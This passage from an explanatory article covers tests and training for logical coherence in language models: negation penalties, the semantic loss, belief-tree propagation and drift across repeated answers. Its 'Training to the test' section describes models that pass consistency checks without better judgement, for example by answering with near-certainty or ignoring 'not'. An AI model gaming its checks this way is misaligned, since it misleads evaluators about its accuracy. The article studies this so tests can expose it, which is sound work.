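Training on facts did not make the model more coherent, and the anchor helped only with negation. Agreement between formats improved only with the penalty, as the example of the two authors would suggest. However, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the factual training. The extra 0.016 with the penalty is smaller than the typical variation between runs, so the experiment does not show that the penalty made the model more accurate. The comparison with untrained repair is also uneven, because the repaired model had not been trained on those facts.

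The training carried over to a negation that was not part of it. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the typical profit was almost zero for "it is not the case that", which appeared in training. For "it is false that", which did not appear in training, the profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the penalty.

The score is flawed because a model that gives a claim 1 and its negation 0 passes the test even if it has no idea which is true. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, had a median guaranteed profit of only 0.0001 when all the questions had the same format. But about 90% of its answers were above 0.95 or below 0.05, even though many claims were about invented people and objects, for which 0.5 was the honest answer. SmolLM3-3B was confident about real things but much less confident about invented ones, so not all small models give such extreme answers.

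### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models on facts and rules, such as that an albatross is a bird and that every bird is an animal. Their penalty, the *semantic loss*, treats the model's answers as independent and calculates the probability that the rule holds. For a claim with probability *p* and a negation with probability *n*, exactly one of them is true with probability

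p(1 − n) + (1 − p)n,

and the penalty is minus the logarithm of this number.

The semantic loss rewards certainty as well as consistency. Coherent answers of 0.70 and 0.30 make the expression 0.58 and the penalty 0.54, while incoherent answers of 0.90 and 0.30 make the expression 0.66 and the penalty only 0.42. Rewarding certainty does little harm when the claims are settled facts, such as those about albatrosses, but it would push a model towards false confidence on open questions, such as what the first Americans ate.

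Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on different sets of rules and then scored its true-or-false answers.

| Training | Facts correct (F1 score) | Obeys implications | Opposite answers to a claim and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both rules together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implication alone, the model gave a claim and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. A model that had learned the facts but ignored the word "not" would get this result. Training on both rules gave the best overall balance, though it lowered the other two scores.

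Some of the improvement carried over to new material. After training on six broad categories, such as dogs and cars, the model was better at applying their properties to 432 narrower ones. Its score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 on facts and from 0.26 to 0.42 on negation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird".

Training can also reduce the drift in a model's probabilities when it answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. A coherent model's probabilities should not move in a predictable direction, because its own guesses contain no new evidence. Llama's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Further training reduced the drift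 without lowering accuracy, but so did putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt. At least part of this incoherence therefore depends on what is in the model's context.

### Leaving the calculation to a belief tree

A separate program can do the probability calculations, with the language model supplying only the inputs. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BTProp, a system of this kind designed to detect false statements. The language model writes claims that support, contradict or follow from a statement, then does the same for each of those claims. A second model labels the logical relations, and the program combines the language model's confidence in all the claims.

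The program interprets that confidence using estimates of how often true and false statements receive each level of confidence. Hou and colleagues made these estimates from 120 labelled examples. Confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements, but also for 32% of the false ones. It was below 0.2 for 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

In one of their examples, the model gives only 0.1 to the true statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. It gives 0.9 to a claim that follows from the statement and 0.1 to a claim that contradicts it. The program compares how well each possibility explains these three numbers:

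- If the statement is true, the claim that follows from it is true and the contradicting claim is false, so the result is 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234.
- If the statement is false, either of the other claims could be true or false. The program gives each possibility a weight of one half, and the result is 0.30 × 0.485 × 0.21 = 0.0306.

The probability that the statement is true is therefore 0.0234/(0.0234 + 0.0306), or about 0.43. Using only the model's answer of 0.1 would have given 0.29, and adding a second pair of related claims with the same confidences would raise the result to 0.59.

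The belief tree brought modest gains. If we pick one true and one false passage at random from a set of science answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo is more confident in the true one 75.5% of the time, and the tree raised this to 79.1%. The gain was similar on a general fact-checking set, but on biographies the tree did slightly worse than a simpler method that compares a statement with other answers from the model. The choice of related claims also matters. When the system used only supporting and contradicting claims, its score on the science set was 70.2%, lower than with no tree.

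Hou and colleagues say the system's main limitation is the time it takes, because each extra layer multiplies the number of claims. Calanzone and colleagues point out that external solvers ensure consistency only within a single calculation. If one user asks about a claim and another asks about its negation, the system will build a different tree for each, and the answers may conflict.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that such programs should treat a model's output as evidence about a claim, not as an established fact or a final probability. BTProp does this with a table in which a confidence of at least 0.9 is only about twice as common for true statements as for false ones, so a confidence that high at most doubles the program's odds that a statement is true. But the table comes from a particular set of biographies, and there is still no general way to decide how strongly a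 model's output should count as evidence.

### Training to the test

Coherence is a useful sign of good judgement partly because most developers have not trained models for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model optimized to improve its consistency score may do so without forecasting any better.

A tester should therefore keep some types of rule out of training entirely, because testing a trained rule on new claims may miss the problem. Llama 2 obeyed implications almost perfectly after training on them, and the problem appeared only in the negation test. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the rule closest to a narrower-claim test was the one for "A and B". Training on negation left the average profit on that rule at 0.069, almost the same as before any training.

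| What training may have produced | Tests it can pass | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to everything | Paraphrase, entailment if ties pass | Conditional probability, or new evidence |
| Near-certain answers | Negation, entailment if ties pass | Claims about invented things, or accuracy on known facts |
| Indifference to "not" | Entailment between positive claims | Negation |
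| A habit tied to one phrase | Negation in the trained wording | The same complement in new words |

Some rules are easier to satisfy by chance than others. If each statement is true or false at random, the implication rule "if A, then B" holds in three of the four possible cases, but the negation rule "exactly one of A and B is true" holds in only two. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline to rescale its scores so that chance counts as zero, which turns a raw 0.90 into 0.60 for implication and 0.80 for negation.

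New evidence is a good check because it requires the answers to change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between the changes that the theorem requires and the changes a model makes. Constant answers can't score well on this measure, but they do satisfy the law of total probability, so a check based on that law works best on problems with known probabilities, like those that Potash used.

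A tester can also make the checks harder to predict. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an opponent that looks for questions on which the model will contradict itself. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, in which a small network chose among bets on four genuine pairs and four decoys that were not labelled as such. The share of its stake on the genuine pairs rose from about 50% to 75%, and the language model became about as coherent as it had with the exact penalty. However, the network only chose from a list, and finding contradictions in ordinary text would be much harder.

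None of these checks can replace a test of accuracy. For forecasts, the safest evidence of accuracy comes from events that happen after the model is trained. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, and the outcomes could show whether a more consistent model is also a better forecaster.
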